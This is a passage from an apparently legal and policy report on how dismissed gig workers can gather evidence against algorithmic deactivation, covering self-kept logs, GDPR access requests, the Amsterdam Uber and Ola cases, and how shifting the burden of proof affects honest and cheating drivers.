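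Income records carry a similar risk. Several drivers in the study by Hernandez and colleagues worked for more than one platform and compared what they earned from each. Suppose one of them claims $7,200 for 60 days of lost work, and the same spreadsheet shows $3,000 from a rival app during those days. The company will argue that the real loss was $4,200. Washington's formula does not deduct such earnings, but a court elsewhere might. A mileage log can also cause trouble with the tax office if it shows fewer business miles than the driver claimed. Deleting the awkward entries once a dispute is likely would be worse, because a court may penalise the worker for destroying evidence.

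Leaks are another danger. A driver's log may reveal where the driver and passengers live, and dashcam footage may show passengers' faces. Two of the freelancers in the Upwork study feared that clients would blame them for a leak of confidential information even if they had not caused it. Another freelancer limited what he collected because of the GDPR, the European data protection law. A shared database increases the risk because one breach could expose everyone in it. Hsieh, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*, ask how researchers and campaigners could use group totals while protecting workers' privacy, and who should govern the data. They posed these questions for a workshop and did not claim to have answered them.

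Good design can reduce these risks. A tool can keep the log encrypted on the worker's phone, record locations only during working hours, and send a union only the records for the days in dispute. It can also let workers decide who sees which records. In *Measured Enough*, Abdalazim, Zanardi and colleagues (2026) found that academics wanted control over whether, how and with whom a tracking system shared reports on their performance. Dismissed couriers have at least as much reason to want this control, though privacy settings would not protect them from a court order.

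Automatic deletion helps only if the tool keeps records for long enough. Washington's wage formula requires 12 weeks of earnings, so a tool that deleted each record after 30 days would lose nearly two thirds of that evidence, even if the driver saved the rest on the day of the deactivation.

Designers can also make a private log harder to dispute. At the end of each day, the tool could calculate a cryptographic hash of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It would send the union only the hash and the date. If the worker later produced the log, the union could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the file since that day. Until then, the union would learn nothing about the worker's movements. But the method cannot show that the original entries were true, so a log of fake GPS positions would also pass.

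### Retaliation and contract terms

Some workers are afraid to collect evidence. Five of the 16 Upwork freelancers feared backlash, damage to their reputation or legal consequences. Two said that clients' contracts or non-disclosure agreements could prevent them from gathering data, and one thought gathering it was nearly impossible if the platform did not allow it. The driver who left the Gig2Gether trial had a similar fear about Uber's policies. Interviews like these are good evidence that fear discourages workers from keeping records, but they cannot show how often companies punish workers for doing so.

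The risk depends heavily on the method. A diary or a photograph of the worker's own screen is hard for a platform to detect and seldom requires access to its systems. Platforms' terms commonly prohibit scraping (automated copying of data) and sharing a login, so a tool that signs in to a worker's account may breach them even if it collects only that worker's trips. The login may also look like fraud. If Uber flagged Hardin's account for a login from another device, as he says, it could plausibly do the same when a data service logs in. FareShare's users have less to fear because most come to the union after losing their accounts, but a driver who starts a log before any trouble arises could still lose their account.

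Workers under surveillance often resist in quieter ways. In the study by Sum and colleagues, they complained to one another online, disguised what they were doing, deliberately worked slowly or quit. A marketing coordinator in Mexico said that a colleague clicked at random after finishing her work so that the tracking app would count her as productive. The clicking may have protected the colleague's job, but if her employer later accused her of idleness, she could hardly rely on activity data she had faked. Sum and colleagues acknowledge that using the word "surveillance" in recruiting may have attracted people with worse experiences, so the study is better evidence of what workers do than of how common it is.

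A worker can avoid many contract problems by keeping records in a simpler way. One 62-year-old Flex driver in the study by Hernandez and colleagues used pen and paper, which involves no access to Amazon's software. A contract term that forbids something the law protects may also be unenforceable, but the worker would have to go to court to find out, which is little help to someone who needs the account to pay this month's rent.

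### How platforms adapt

A tool that works today may stop working if the platform responds to it. Dasgupta and colleagues asked managers how platforms react when couriers try to influence or evade the algorithms that manage them. They conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for a total of ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Twelve of the managers still worked for one of these platforms.

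Couriers rejected orders repeatedly so that the system would raise the fee, and they went on strike by logging off together. Others were dishonest. They faked their locations, opened duplicate accounts or marked food as delivered when they had kept it.

According to Dasgupta and colleagues, platforms respond in three stages. They first notice that something is wrong, which the managers said often happened by luck and could take a week or two. They then decide whether it is gaming, fraud or a protest. Finally, they choose a response based on the company's priorities. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but nobody cared because the business was growing.

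Once platforms did care, they changed the system for everyone. One capped the fee for an order at £45, which limited what couriers could gain by repeatedly rejecting it. It also introduced regular face checks and a two-digit code that couriers had to enter at handover. The code cut the share of orders that couriers marked as delivered but customers never received from about 2% to about 0.2%. Faked locations led to closer tracking, even of couriers who had never faked one. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a loophole end up testing the system for the platform without pay.

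The managers were talking about gaming, fraud and strikes, so applying this to self-monitoring is an inference, but a reasonable one for tools that try to discover hidden rules. If pooled records revealed the score at which a platform deactivates drivers, some drivers would try to stay just above it, and the platform would have a reason to change it. The Shipt Calculator depended on a published pay formula, and a company that changed its formula every month would be much harder to check. Even a new screen layout could stop a tool from reading screenshots.

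Adaptation does much less damage to a record of past events. If a driver photographed a locked gate in August, a new app version in September does not change what the photograph shows. Some of the countermeasures also produce evidence that helps honest workers. A courier accused of keeping a customer's food could point out that the customer's code was entered at the door. A successful face check at the right time would answer an accusation of account sharing far better than a month of location data, but the result is on the platform's servers.

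The study also gives workers a reason to act together openly. One manager said that a strike before Valentine's Day cost the company "like 13k", which was "peanuts". But managers described meeting couriers' representatives and looking for common ground with them, partly because strikes could harm the company's reputation. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that collective action may be more likely to win talks and concessions than secret individual tactics, which tend to bring new restrictions for everyone. Managers have an interest in presenting their companies as willing to talk, and only nine of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn invitations agreed to an interview. Still, a union that openly collects drivers' records and brings them to a meeting is better placed than a driver who secretly tests the algorithm, because the union can ask for a change in the rules.

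### A checklist for using a log

| Point in dispute | What a log can help establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Where the worker's phone was | Who was holding it |
| Delivery | That the worker reached the address, or what blocked the way | What the customer told the platform |
| Account sharing | That the phone's movements match the trips | That nobody else logged in |
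| Pay | What the worker earned and lost | Whether the deactivation was justified |
| Ratings | When a displayed rating changed | How the platform calculated it, or the cut-off for deactivation |
| Treatment of other workers | A pattern, if enough workers pool their records | That the pattern explains one worker's case |
| Review by a person | What messages the worker sent and received | Whether anyone read them before deciding |

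## Getting the employer's records through access rights

A driver accused of account sharing needs the platform's login records and has a right to request them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. The right covers self-employed couriers as well as employees, so a platform cannot avoid it by calling its workers independent contractors.

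### Making a request

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles workers to a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Workers should ask for both. A company must provide the copy however it reached its decision, but it may have to explain the logic only if the decision was fully automated.

The worker does not have to give a reason for making an access request. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records even though the patient wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

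A request for "all my data" can produce more than one person can use. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, found that Uber typically answered British drivers' requests with 40 to 45 files, which needed a lot of cleaning before anyone could read them. It helps to name the records that matter. After a deactivation for account sharing, these would include:

- the time, device and approximate location of each login in the relevant weeks;
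- the result of every face check, with the photos that the system compared;
- any fraud or risk score, the date of each change, and the cut-off for deactivation;
- complaints about the driver, with customers' names removed;
- notes of the driver's calls and messages to support;
- the dates on which staff opened the driver's file, and why they did so.

The cut-off is not data about the driver, so the company may have to disclose it only as part of an explanation. In another 2023 ruling, about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not which staff. The dates are useful if the platform claims that a person reviewed the case, because a review is unlikely if nobody opened the file before the deactivation.

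Article 20 adds a right to receive some data in a machine-readable format. It covers data the worker supplied and data the app recorded, such as trips, but not scores the company calculated. The format matters because, as Dubal reports in *Data Laws at Work*, some companies have sent data in forms a computer could not analyse.

The company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex and it explains the delay within the first month. Amazon gave Stephen Normandin ten days to appeal, and a European driver on similar terms would have to appeal before the data arrived. The driver should therefore send the request on the day of the deactivation and mention it in the appeal.

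A company may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that it is. It may also withhold data to protect its own trade secrets or other people's rights, such as a passenger's privacy. These reasons usually justify blacking out part of a document, but rarely sending nothing. A company that refuses must give its reasons and tell the worker about the right to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

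An incomplete answer to an access request is harder to deal with than a refusal. According to *Data Laws at Work*, Uber gave drivers telematics data (readings of how the vehicle moved) in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. The drivers could not tell whether Uber had stopped collecting the data or stopped handing it over.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Losing an account is clearly serious enough, so most disputes are about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

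In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A dismissed driver could then no longer argue that automation was unnecessary because a manager could have decided. The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A platform might try to use this against a driver who wants evidence for a dismissal claim. Neither proposal changes the GDPR until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it. A worker should check which text was in force on the date of the decision.

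In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Companies can now make solely automated decisions more freely, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. A failed face check may still fall under the stricter rules, because it uses biometric data. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". It also limits the access right to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find.

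British drivers may also be able to use the EU rules if the company that controls their data is based in the EU. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a Dutch lawsuit against Uber, includes British drivers in the claim because Uber B.V. is established in Amsterdam.

### Contradictory judgments in 2021

Drivers had already been suing in Amsterdam for several years, with support from Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). One of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, lost his Uber account over alleged account sharing. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, the app had detected two sign-in attempts from different locations, and Abdalla said Uber gave him no evidence. A month later, London's transport authority revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for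 rival apps either.

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate Abdalla and five other drivers. It declared that Uber had based the deactivations solely on automated processing, and annulled them. Uber had a week to restore the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Uber had not appeared in court, so this was a default judgment. A Dutch court grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. Nobody had tested the drivers' account of how Uber worked, so the judgment is weak evidence that Uber's system dismissed people without human review. Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered", as IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated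 process, court says* reports, and planned to contest it, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021).

The same court reached a different result on 11 March, in cases the companies did defend. Uber said its risk staff investigated suspected fraud and that at least two of them had to agree before it deactivated a driver. The court accepted this, so Article 22 did not apply and Uber did not owe those drivers an explanation. It also found that the drivers had not shown that Uber's system for matching them with passengers affected them seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

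The drivers did better against Ola, another ride-hailing company, because the court found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) reports that Ola had to be more open about the data behind its suspensions and wage penalties. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said this was the first time a court had applied Article 22 to workers. The default judgment only became public in April, after the March rulings, so press coverage of it could easily give the impression that the court had changed its mind.

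Under the March rulings, a dismissed driver had to show that no person had really made the decision before they could obtain an explanation of it. Uber held the evidence for that, and the driver needed the explanation to get at it. If Uber said that two employees had reviewed the file, the driver had no evidence to contradict it. Pitane Blue reports that the unions objected to how much of the burden of proof the court had placed on workers.

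### How the appeal court tested human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in all three cases. In the deactivation case, it found that the review by Uber's risk team in Kraków was little more than symbolic. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the drivers had no personal contact with Uber about the decision. Uber also failed to make clear its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

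The court relied on European guidelines under which oversight must be "meaningful and not merely symbolic". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The company is also supposed to record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

A judge who applies this test needs details of what the reviewers did. If a reviewer confirms 300 fraud alerts in a shift of seven and a half hours, each gets 90 seconds on average, which is not long enough to read a driver's explanation and check it against the trips. The share of alerts that reviewers reject is less informative, because a share near zero could mean either that they approve alerts without checking them or that the software is very accurate.

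Uber told TaxiPoint it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes" (*Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists*). The court did, however, reject one driver's request.

The ruling made the circle easier to escape, but lawyers can read it in two ways. The court may have partly reversed the burden of proof, a possibility raised in lecture slides published by Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch blog on data law. Or the drivers may still have had the burden, but Uber described its review too vaguely to cast doubt on their claim. On either reading, a company cannot defeat a request merely by saying that a person was involved.

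In the Ola case, the court asked whether a machine alone had produced the driver's fraud score, because the score itself had serious effects on the driver. The company had argued that the question was whether it made automated decisions based on the score. The court's approach matters for dismissals because a manager who signs off a termination may simply be accepting a score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

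The appeal court required the companies to disclose the factors behind their decisions and how much weight these carried overall, but not the algorithms themselves. It also rejected the companies' trade secrets defence. As Metikoš explains, withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate when they could have disclosed part of the information.

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The wording of Article 15 is ambiguous, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. The court's narrow reading leaves a serious gap when a manager genuinely reviews a driver's case but trusts a fraud score based on a faulty login record. The decision is then not solely automated, so the driver might get no explanation of the score unless a court treated the score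 as a decision of its own.

Winning in court also did not guarantee that drivers received the information. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found that Uber had not complied with the order about two dismissed drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* adds that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business. Ola did provide some explanations, but they could contain little detail. According to *Data Laws at Work*, Ola explained how it assigned trips by listing factors "such as" a driver's cancellations, the car's fuel type and the fraud score, without saying how much each one counted.

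### Explanations and trade secrets after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice set a stricter standard for explanations on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. She asked for an explanation of the rating.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand the result from either. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome.

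A platform could meet this standard in a few sentences, though "Our systems detected irregular activity" would not be enough. The platform might tell a driver that a login from a second phone, eight minutes after a login across town, had raised the driver's fraud score from 55 to 83, and that it deactivates accounts at 80. The driver could then check the time and the phone.

The court also held that a company that wants to keep information from the worker as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from access. The worker may never see the secret material, but the company no longer makes the final decision on whether it is secret.

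The ruling concerned an automated decision, so it did not settle whether dismissed workers can demand explanations when a person was genuinely involved in the decision. British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

### Pooled requests and Uber's pay

A group of workers can learn more from access requests than one worker can. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, argues that unions are better placed than individuals to bring these cases, especially where the law allows them to sue on behalf of a group. Binns and colleagues, working with Worker Info Exchange, used data from a large set of requests to analyse more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024.

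Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. It removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid, so drivers could not work out Uber's cut from their own logs. But the files Uber sent in response to access requests still included fares. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers matched fares to drivers' pay by time. They could not calculate Uber's cut for the year before dynamic pricing, because the fare column for that period apparently contained something other than fares.

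They then compared hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, in the year before the change and the year after:

| Hours counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The figures in both rows are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, a split similar to the one at Shipt.

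Uber said that its cut had stayed stable, and the average was still 25%. But the median was 29%, and Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. If it takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the average rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50 in fares, or 31%. The average rate across trips can therefore stay the same while the company keeps more of the money.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and people who seek help from Worker Info Exchange are more likely to have had problems. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed, so the researchers could not tell how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing. The result is still stronger than one based on screenshots, because the figures came from Uber's own systems.

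Drivers are now going to court with data they obtained through access requests. WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries and argues that automated pay and trip allocation breach Article 22. Its economists, Oxera, made a preliminary estimate that 66.7% of the British drivers in the data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. These figures were produced for the claimant, and Uber can challenge them.

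The same approach could in principle test a deactivation rule. If Uber's files contained fraud alerts for drivers who kept their accounts as well as those who lost them, researchers could see which alerts usually led to deactivation. But they would need access requests from both groups, and drivers without problems have little reason to make one.

### Access and success in 39 employment cases

Workers who obtain evidence seem to win far more often. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions, 39 of them in employment. Twelve of the employment cases were ongoing. In the other 27, the side challenging the algorithm succeeded in all 21 cases where it had full or partial access to evidence, and in none of the six where it had no access.

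These figures are much weaker evidence than they look because of how Stewart chose and coded the cases. Stewart searched legal databases, enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and lists kept by campaigners. Such sources favour prominent cases, and lawyers rarely file claims they cannot prove. One person coded all the cases. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access for 47, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would have agreed.

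Another problem is that Stewart's definition of access made cases with strong arguments more likely to count as cases with access. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general.

Some of the entries are also weak evidence about access. Three of the six failures were claims by Uber or Lyft drivers that arbitration clauses kept out of court, so better evidence would not have helped. Four of the 21 successes come from the Dutch Uber and Ola litigation, where the drivers were suing for access to data. Many of the others concerned pay, biometric data or employment status.

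The coding also contains errors. Stewart's text says a claim about LinkedIn salaries failed despite access, but the case list records no access. The text also counts a Belgian Deliveroo case as a loss, while the list seems to record it as a success. Correcting both would give 20 successes in the 22 cases with access and none in the five without.

Stewart accepts that the figures cannot show that access causes success, and argues more narrowly that claimants should not lose because they could not get the evidence. *Saas v. Major Lindsey*, one of the six failed cases, fits that argument well. According to the case list, the claimant had no evidence that AI was involved and could only speculate.

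Stewart proposes letting people test the system that assessed them. A rejected job applicant could change one detail, such as a graduation year, and see whether the score changed. This goes further than the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company can choose which differences to describe. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests, since fraudsters could use them to learn how to avoid detection. Most drivers accused of account sharing would therefore need a representative.

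### Dubal's objection to transparency

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, concluded from the Dutch litigation that the drivers had won the wrong kind of right. She argues in *Data Laws at Work* that the GDPR treats workers like consumers, who can refuse a service once they know how it uses their data. A courier who learns that an app penalises refused orders cannot realistically give up the app, because the courier needs the income. Employment law also gives the employer authority over the worker, so consent means little and asking awkward questions is risky.

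Dubal also objects that knowing the rule may not help workers. Leaked documents suggest that Amazon has dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom 25%. If 100 workers learn this and all work 10% faster, 25 of them are still in the bottom quarter. Rules also change while a case is in progress. James Farrar, the former Uber driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, told her: "We understand the logic and then the rule changes." Dubal would instead prohibit automated systems from setting wages or dismissing workers, require employers to disclose information without being asked, and have outsiders audit their systems.

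This is a strong argument against relying on transparency alone, but enforcing a prohibition also requires evidence. If the law banned automated dismissal, Uber could still say that two employees in Kraków had made the decision, and a court would need their records to check this. A minimum wage claim likewise requires proof of hours and pay.

Farrar met this difficulty when he sued Uber over his employment status. The company produced figures for a week in which he had worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the rides it offered, and used the refusals to argue that he was running his own business. Farrar eventually found an old Uber document showing that he had completed far more trips per hour than Uber expected of a productive driver. He realised that he needed control of his data to prove that he was an employee.

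Dubal partly accepts this reply, reporting that access requests have helped some drivers get their jobs back and that the Dutch cases may help others prove how closely Uber controls them. An explanation of one decision may be enough for someone who wants one account restored, even if the rule behind it changes the following week.

The reply shows that courts need the employer's records, but it doesn't show that each worker should have to request them. Dubal's proposal for automatic disclosure would spare workers the delay and cost of suing. It would still depend on companies obeying, and Uber let penalties of €4,000 a day build up. If a company still withholds its records, a court can decide the case only if it is allowed to count their absence against the company.

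## How a presumption moves the burden of proof

A presumption is a rule about what a court should conclude when evidence is missing. Many legal systems, for example, presume that a person is dead if nobody who would normally hear from them has done so for seven years. The family has to prove the trigger fact, the seven years of silence. The court then accepts the presumed fact, the death, without proof. A life insurer can rebut the presumption by showing that the missing person withdrew money from their bank last month. If the insurer produces no evidence that the person is alive, the family wins.

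A presumption of innocence at work would have the same parts. Suppose a platform closes a driver's account, alleging that the driver shared it. The driver would have to prove only that the platform closed the account over alleged misconduct, which the deactivation email should be enough to show. The court would then presume that the driver did not share the account. The platform could rebut this with evidence such as the photos from a failed face check, but would lose if it produced none.

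The driver must be able to prove the trigger without the platform's records, or the presumption will never take effect. If drivers first had to show that no person had made the decision, they would face the same circular problem as the Uber drivers in Amsterdam in March 2021.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

"Burden of proof" can mean the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the court is undecided, or the evidential burden, which is the duty to produce enough evidence for the court to consider a point. Some presumptions shift only the evidential burden, while others shift both.

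Suppose the platform's fraud analyst testifies that the driver failed a face check, but the platform has deleted the photo. The driver testifies that the phone's camera was broken. The judge finds them equally believable.

If the presumption shifted only the evidential burden, the analyst's testimony ended the presumption's effect. The driver, who brought the claim, still has to persuade the judge and therefore loses. If the presumption also shifted the burden of persuasion, the platform has to persuade the judge, so the platform loses.

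| State of the evidence | Only the evidential burden shifts | The burden of persuasion shifts too |
|---|---|---|
| The platform produces nothing | Driver wins | Driver wins |
| The driver's account is more likely | Driver wins | Driver wins |
| The two accounts are equally likely | Driver loses | Driver wins |
| The platform's account is more likely | Driver loses | Driver loses |

The versions differ in only one row, but many cases will fall in that row because records are missing or ambiguous. American federal courts use the weaker version by default in civil cases, so a legislature that wants the stronger one has to write it into the statute. Even the weaker version would have helped Stephen Normandin, because Amazon would have had to produce a witness or a document about the locked gate instead of a form email.

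### An invented example with 10,000 drivers

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 (1%) cheat and 9,900 are honest. Its fraud flag catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers. It therefore flags 90 cheats and 198 honest drivers, or 288 people in total. The flag misses the other 10 cheats whichever side has the burden of proof.

Of the 288 drivers flagged, only 90, or 31%, are cheats. There are 99 honest drivers for every cheat, so a 2% error rate among honest drivers produces more false flags than true ones. The platform could truthfully say that its flag is wrong about only 2% of honest drivers, and a judge might mistakenly take this to mean that a flagged driver is 98% likely to be a cheat.

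Suppose the platform deactivates all 288 drivers, they all contest it, and neither side has any further evidence. If the drivers have the burden of persuasion, all 198 honest drivers lose their work. If the platform has it, all 288 return, including the 90 cheats.

Now suppose the platform bears the burden of proof and looks for other evidence, such as face-check photos. It finds enough to win against 80% of the flagged cheats, so 72 stay out and 18 return. It also finds misleading evidence, perhaps a photo taken in bad light, against 10% of the flagged honest drivers, so about 20 of them lose and 178 return.

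Suppose instead that the burden stays on the drivers, but they have a self-monitoring tool that clears 30% of the honest ones. About 59 honest drivers return and 139 lose. If no cheat can fool the tool, all 90 cheats stay out.

Compared with leaving the burden on drivers who have this tool, moving it to the platform saves about 119 more honest drivers from dismissal and lets 18 more cheats return, or 6.6 honest drivers for each cheat. Keeping the burden on drivers therefore makes sense only if reinstating one cheat does more harm than wrongly dismissing six honest drivers. That is hard to defend if the cheats exaggerate their waiting time, but easier if they lend their accounts to unlicensed strangers who carry passengers.

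The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone:

| Assumption | Burden on platform: honest drivers who lose | Burden on platform: cheats who return | Burden on drivers: honest drivers who lose | Burden on drivers: cheats who return | Honest drivers saved per extra cheat reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 18 | 139 | 0 | 6.6 |
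| 5% of drivers cheat | 19 | 90 | 133 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Flag catches 0.5% of honest drivers | 5 | 18 | 35 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Platform finds evidence against 40% of flagged cheats | 20 | 54 | 139 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Tool clears 80% of honest drivers | 20 | 18 | 40 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Tool clears 95% of honest drivers | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0 | None saved |
| A fifth of flagged cheats fool the tool | 20 | 18 | 139 | 18 | No extra cheats |

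If the other figures stay the same, the tool would have to clear more than 90% of honest drivers for putting the burden of proof on drivers to wrongly exclude fewer of them than putting it on the platform. That is unlikely when drivers are accused of account sharing, which a location log cannot disprove. And if a fifth of the cheats can fake their logs, putting the burden on drivers no longer keeps out more cheats than putting it on the platform.

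Self-monitoring tools are still useful when the platform has the burden of proof. If a tool clears 30% of the 20 honest drivers against whom the platform found misleading evidence, 14 lose instead of 20.

When 5% of drivers cheat, the system flags 450 cheats and 190 honest drivers, so 70% of its flags are correct. The platform could then argue that a flag alone shows that a driver more likely than not cheated. If a court accepted this, all 190 honest drivers would lose, even though the platform had the burden of proof. To protect them, the court would have to require evidence specific to each driver.

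The example also assumes that every driver contests the decision. If only one in ten of the honest drivers does, and the platform doesn't have to prove anything until a driver contests, about 18 get their accounts back and 180 don't. A rule requiring the platform to find its evidence before closing an account would also protect drivers who don't contest.

The error rates would help any driver who could obtain them. A lawyer who knew that 69% of flags were false could tell the judge that the flag by itself proved very little. But the platform has the data, and it may never have calculated the rates, which would require investigating a sample of flagged drivers to find out how many had really cheated. The missing figure hurts the driver if the driver bears the burden of proof, but if the platform bears it, the platform is left with unreliable evidence that it cannot defend.

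### The standard of proof

The phrase "presumption of innocence" comes from criminal law, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the presumption only determines who has to prove the accusation. The standard of proof determines how strong that proof must be, and a legislature can adopt one without the other. For example, a shop that sues a customer over an unpaid bill has to prove the debt, but only has to show that the customer more likely than not owes the money.

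The invented platform has further evidence against about 92 drivers, 72 of whom (78%) are cheats. If the evidence is equally strong in each case, the platform wins all 92 cases under the civil standard. Courts do not define the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a percentage, but if it required 95% certainty, the platform would lose every case. The 20 honest drivers would then return to work, along with 72 more cheats.

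Criminal courts accept a drawback of this kind because the state can imprison people. A dismissal is less severe, and wrongly reinstating a driver may put passengers at risk. A higher standard is easier to justify where the accusation could follow the worker to the next job, as an accusation of theft might. American courts already use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some serious civil allegations.

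A presumption of innocence under the civil standard would still be stricter on employers than some existing dismissal law. In a British misconduct case, it is usually enough that the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The employer does not have to prove that the employee did it, so an innocent employee can lose if the employer investigated reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion.

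### The ILO convention on dismissal

In many countries, employers already have to prove their reasons for dismissal. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, set out the main international rules in its *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982 (No. 158)*. Article 4 forbids dismissal without a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, or with the needs of the business. Under Article 9, workers should not have to "bear alone the burden of proving that the termination was not justified".

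Under Article 9, a country can require the employer to prove a valid reason, allow the tribunal to reach a conclusion from both sides' evidence, or do both. A country can therefore comply with the convention without adopting a full presumption of innocence. The choice matters for an algorithmic dismissal because a tribunal that only weighs the evidence still needs a rule for cases where the records are missing and the evidence is evenly balanced.

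Article 7 resembles the presumption of dignity. An employer must give workers a chance to answer allegations about their conduct or performance before dismissing them, unless it "cannot reasonably be expected to provide this opportunity", and the employer has to justify that exception. Deactivating workers automatically and letting them appeal afterwards reverses the order that the convention requires.

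However, the convention covers "employed persons", so a platform can argue that it does not protect self-employed couriers. Countries may also exclude workers on probation, on fixed-term contracts or in short casual jobs. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it. Australia, where deactivated platform workers can now take their cases to a tribunal, has been a party since 1993, according to UNHCR's *ILO Convention C158*. The United States and the United Kingdom have not ratified it.

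### An opaque pay system at Danfoss

European discrimination law goes further by letting an employer's secrecy help to shift the burden. The leading case concerned Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service. A Czech government summary of the case, Úřad vlády ČR's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, explains that a union sued on behalf of two women. The union showed that men earned more on average than women in each woman's pay group, but it could not show why, because employees could not tell how Danfoss had calculated any particular supplement.

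In October 1989 the EU Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The court reasoned that employees would otherwise have no effective protection, because they could establish only the difference in average pay.

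The union therefore needed evidence about the system's results, not its workings. In *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, Aloisi recommends the same approach to algorithms. Without seeing the code, a group of drivers could compare who lost their accounts, though they would need records from many people.

Danfoss could still justify pay supplements for training, or for flexibility about hours and places of work, by showing that these mattered for an employee's particular tasks. It needed no special justification for rewarding length of service, because the court assumed that experience generally improves performance.

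That assumption was itself a presumption in the employer's favour, and the European Court of Justice later limited it in *Case C-17/05* (2006), known as *Cadman*. The case concerned a pay system that rewarded length of service. *Equal pay for men and women*, from Jurisprudence of the European Union, summarises the decision as moving the burden to the employer only if the worker can substantiate that discrimination is likely. A platform might rely on similar reasoning to defend a simple criterion, such as the number of completed trips, even if the rest of its system were opaque.

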